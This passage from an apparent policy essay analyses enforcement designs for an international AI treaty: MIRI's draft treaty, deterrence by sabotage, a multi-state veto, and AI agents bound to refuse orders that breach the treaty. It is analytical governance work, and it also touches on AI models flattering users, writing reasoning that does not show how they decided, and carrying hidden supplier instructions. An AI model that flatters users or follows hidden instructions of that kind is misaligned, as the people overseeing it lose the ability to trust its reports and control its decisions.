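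The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, but the council can recall him or her at any time by a two-thirds majority. The draft does not require the council to give a reason or hold a hearing. José Bustani lost his job at the OPCW because of the same weakness. A recall procedure is worth having because a captured Director-General could do a lot of harm, but it would be safer if an independent tribunal had to confirm the grounds before the dismissal took effect.

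Under the draft, the Director-General could create and disband technical divisions, including one whose analysts disagreed with the leadership. The Director-General could also change the caps immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to combine speed with oversight, although the draft does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change after it lapsed.

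Several smaller rules decide what happens when the agency does nothing or cannot be sure:

- If the agency does not answer a developer's report within 30 days, the run can go ahead. An official who had taken a bribe would only have to leave the file unread.
- The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, so an official who wanted to harm a developer could keep asking for more time. The developer's government could appeal to the Director-General or the council.
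- If the agency cannot verify how a site is using its chips, the site must switch them off. A rival could exploit this by damaging the site's sensors.
- The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. Unless they had agreed on a list beforehand, the inspected state could reject one name after another.

Under the draft, inspectors must get access to a suspected site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the chemical weapons treaty. A majority of the council can change technical definitions, but any member can block an amendment to the treaty itself. A member can leave after 12 months' notice, but must first give up or destroy its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

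### Deterrence by sabotage

If the agency failed, the draft would let a single member state act on "credible evidence" that anyone was developing superintelligence. The state could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It would have to treat them as a last resort and publish its reasons, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards.

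*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases deterrence on such threats. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its projects, starting with covert cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. Each state holds back because it expects a bid for dominance to fail.

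Deterrence by threat of attack does not rely on an inspectorate that could be captured or a vote that could deadlock. Every state able to attack can enforce the limit, so a violator would have to bribe or frighten all of them. This deterrence offers little to states that cannot attack, since they depend on the judgement of those that can.

Error is the greatest danger. If ten states can sabotage a data centre, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading the evidence in a crisis badly enough to attack, the chance that at least one attacks by mistake is about 40 per cent. In the invented case, only one alarm in twelve was real. An inspectorate that restricts the wrong cluster can apologise and switch it back on, but a government whose data centre has been bombed may retaliate before it hears an explanation. The victim is unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate if it thinks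 the evidence was false, and a review held afterwards cannot prevent the attack.

### Letting each state halt the enforcer

A multi-sovereign plan would keep a central body but give several states their own means of halting it. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing through a licence mechanism. They compare it to deterrence by sabotage, but with less risk of an explosion. They do not expect states to use the veto often and think it would mainly help lagging states bargain for a slower race or a share of the technology.

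Suppose each of the five states has a switch that halts the enforcing system. If a captured director tried to shut down innocent clusters, any one state could prevent it. This safeguard would be lost only if all five switches failed or all five states were captured. But there is a 0.41 chance that at least one captured state can halt the system for a bad reason, and state C would certainly halt it if one of its own clusters came under suspicion.

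The harm from halting the central body depends on its purpose. A switch that halts the body can make a joint AI project safer, and using it only pauses the training the body does on behalf of all its members. But the same switch can make the body useless if its job is to stop prohibited training, because that training can continue during a halt.

A time limit would reduce the problem. A halt by one state might end after seven days unless two others confirmed it. Other states would have that week to examine the evidence against a cluster, but a cluster that was violating the agreement could use the week to complete a training run that was nearly finished. The switches would also have to be independent of the body they control and of one another. If all five ran on the central body's software, a captured supplier could disable them together.

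### Binding an AI system to the treaty's text

Under the proposals so far, the enforcing system's software would obey whoever had the authority to give it orders. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. It builds on an earlier proposal for AI that obeys domestic law. The article mainly discusses agents that states use for work other than enforcement, such as trade, intelligence or military planning, but the same method could apply to an enforcing system.

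Before acting, the agent would identify treaty provisions that the action might breach and work out what they could plausibly mean. If the text was unclear, it would look for other relevant law or past rulings by the treaty's arbitrators. It would then estimate the chance that the action was a breach, and refuse if that chance was above an agreed level. For example, if the head of the inspectorate ordered the agent to stop a compliant cluster in state B, it should find no legal basis and refuse. Human analysts and technicians protect an institution from its own leaders by being able to disobey them, and the agent would do part of that job.

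Having the system refuse unlawful orders protects against wrongful restriction better than against wrongful blocking of enforcement. A captured director could help a violator without giving an unlawful order, by never asking the system to look at the violator's cluster. To prevent this, the treaty would have to give the system duties as well as limits. For example, it could require the system to send every alarm above a certain score to all five states.

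AI systems have become fairly good at legal argument. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading mock trial in international law, judges gave AI-written submissions average to superior marks, some nearly perfect. They found the writing clear and well organised but the legal analysis weaker. Results were more troubling when the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models to identify rules of customary international law, which depend on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method but did not follow it, and relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit organisations.

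A system's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. Models also tend to give answers that please their users, so a government's agent might adopt a strained interpretation that suits the government. The company that supplies the model could deliberately cause the same result through training or hidden instructions. Publishing the instructions would help only if other states could check that the model was using the published version.

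*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments might accept a system they cannot fully explain if they can test it until its answers satisfy them all. The article compares such a system to human judges, whose minds nobody can read either. If a system answered 300 randomly chosen test cases correctly, its error rate on cases of that kind would probably be below 1 per cent. But a violator's lawyers, instead of choosing cases at random, would search for one that the system gets wrong, and every copy of the system would give the same wrong answer.

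### Who interprets and updates the text

Suppose state C's leading company trains two half-size models and merges them, and the treaty does not say whether that counts as one training run. *Treaty-Following AI* considers letting the AI agents decide such questions using the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It also considers special rules for each treaty, with a body of arbitrators to settle disputes.

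Under the Vienna Convention, the agents would read the treaty's words in good faith, in context and in light of its purpose. Human lawyers who follow these rules often disagree. In the snapback dispute, Russia and Britain read the same resolution and reached opposite conclusions about whether sanctions on Iran had returned. An AI system told to enforce that resolution would have had to take a side, and the losing side would have accused its developer of bias.

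Arbitrators could settle legal questions for the system, but this would make them targets for capture. If three of five arbitrators could rule that merged models count separately, anyone who captured three of them could open a loophole in every data centre at once, because the system would apply the ruling. Whoever appoints the arbitrators would therefore have as much influence as the states that hold the keys, and so would whoever sets the probability of illegality at which the system refuses an order. At 1 per cent, the system would refuse almost every order that a good lawyer could question, and at 50 per cent it would carry out orders that were nearly as likely to be illegal as legal.

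The text must be stable for states to trust it, but it would also become outdated as developers find methods its drafters never considered. If every party must agree to an amendment, state D can keep a loophole open by refusing, just as it could keep the old cap in force. If a majority can amend the text, it can bind the system to terms that the minority never accepted. A compromise would let a majority update technical definitions within limits written into the treaty, while changing those limits would still require unanimity. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for flexHEG, where changing a number within a set range would take fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

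The table compares the proposals. For the flexHEG ruleset, it assumes unanimous updates and majority extensions.

| Proposal | Capture | Coercion | Error | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG, verification only | Captured governments can ignore a proven breach | Threats can deter governments from responding | Governments can check the evidence before they act | Nobody responds to the breach |
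| FlexHEG ruleset | One state can block new rules, but imposing a bad one takes all five | Threatening one state is enough to block new rules | A bad rule affects every chip until all five agree to correct it | The old rules continue if a majority extends them |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Eight votes decide at a full meeting, and the Director-General can change the caps for 30 days | Governments can threaten the Director-General with recall | Chips go off when the agency cannot verify their use | Six absent members stop all council decisions |
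| Deterrence by sabotage | No shared body to capture | Threats are the means of enforcement | One state's mistake could start a war | Any capable state can act alone |
| Multi-sovereign plan | One captured state can halt enforcement | Threatening one state has the same effect | Any state can stop a mistaken order | Enforcement stays off unless halts expire |
| Treaty-following AI | The supplier or the arbitrators can change what the system enforces | Nobody can threaten the system, but they can threaten the arbitrators | Every copy misreads the text in the same way | The old text and its loopholes remain |

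These proposals address pressure on states more than threats to the people who work for them. MIRI's draft is a partial exception. It would protect whistleblowers and their families from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and oblige members to offer them asylum. Public officials are covered, but only if they report a breach of the treaty or another activity that could lead to human extinction. The draft's examples of what can be reported, such as hidden chips and false declarations, do not include threats against officials, so an arbitrator whose children were threatened could not be sure of qualifying. Adding such threats to the examples, and offering the families of keyholders, arbitrators and inspectors a safe place to live before anyone threatened them, would require no new technology.
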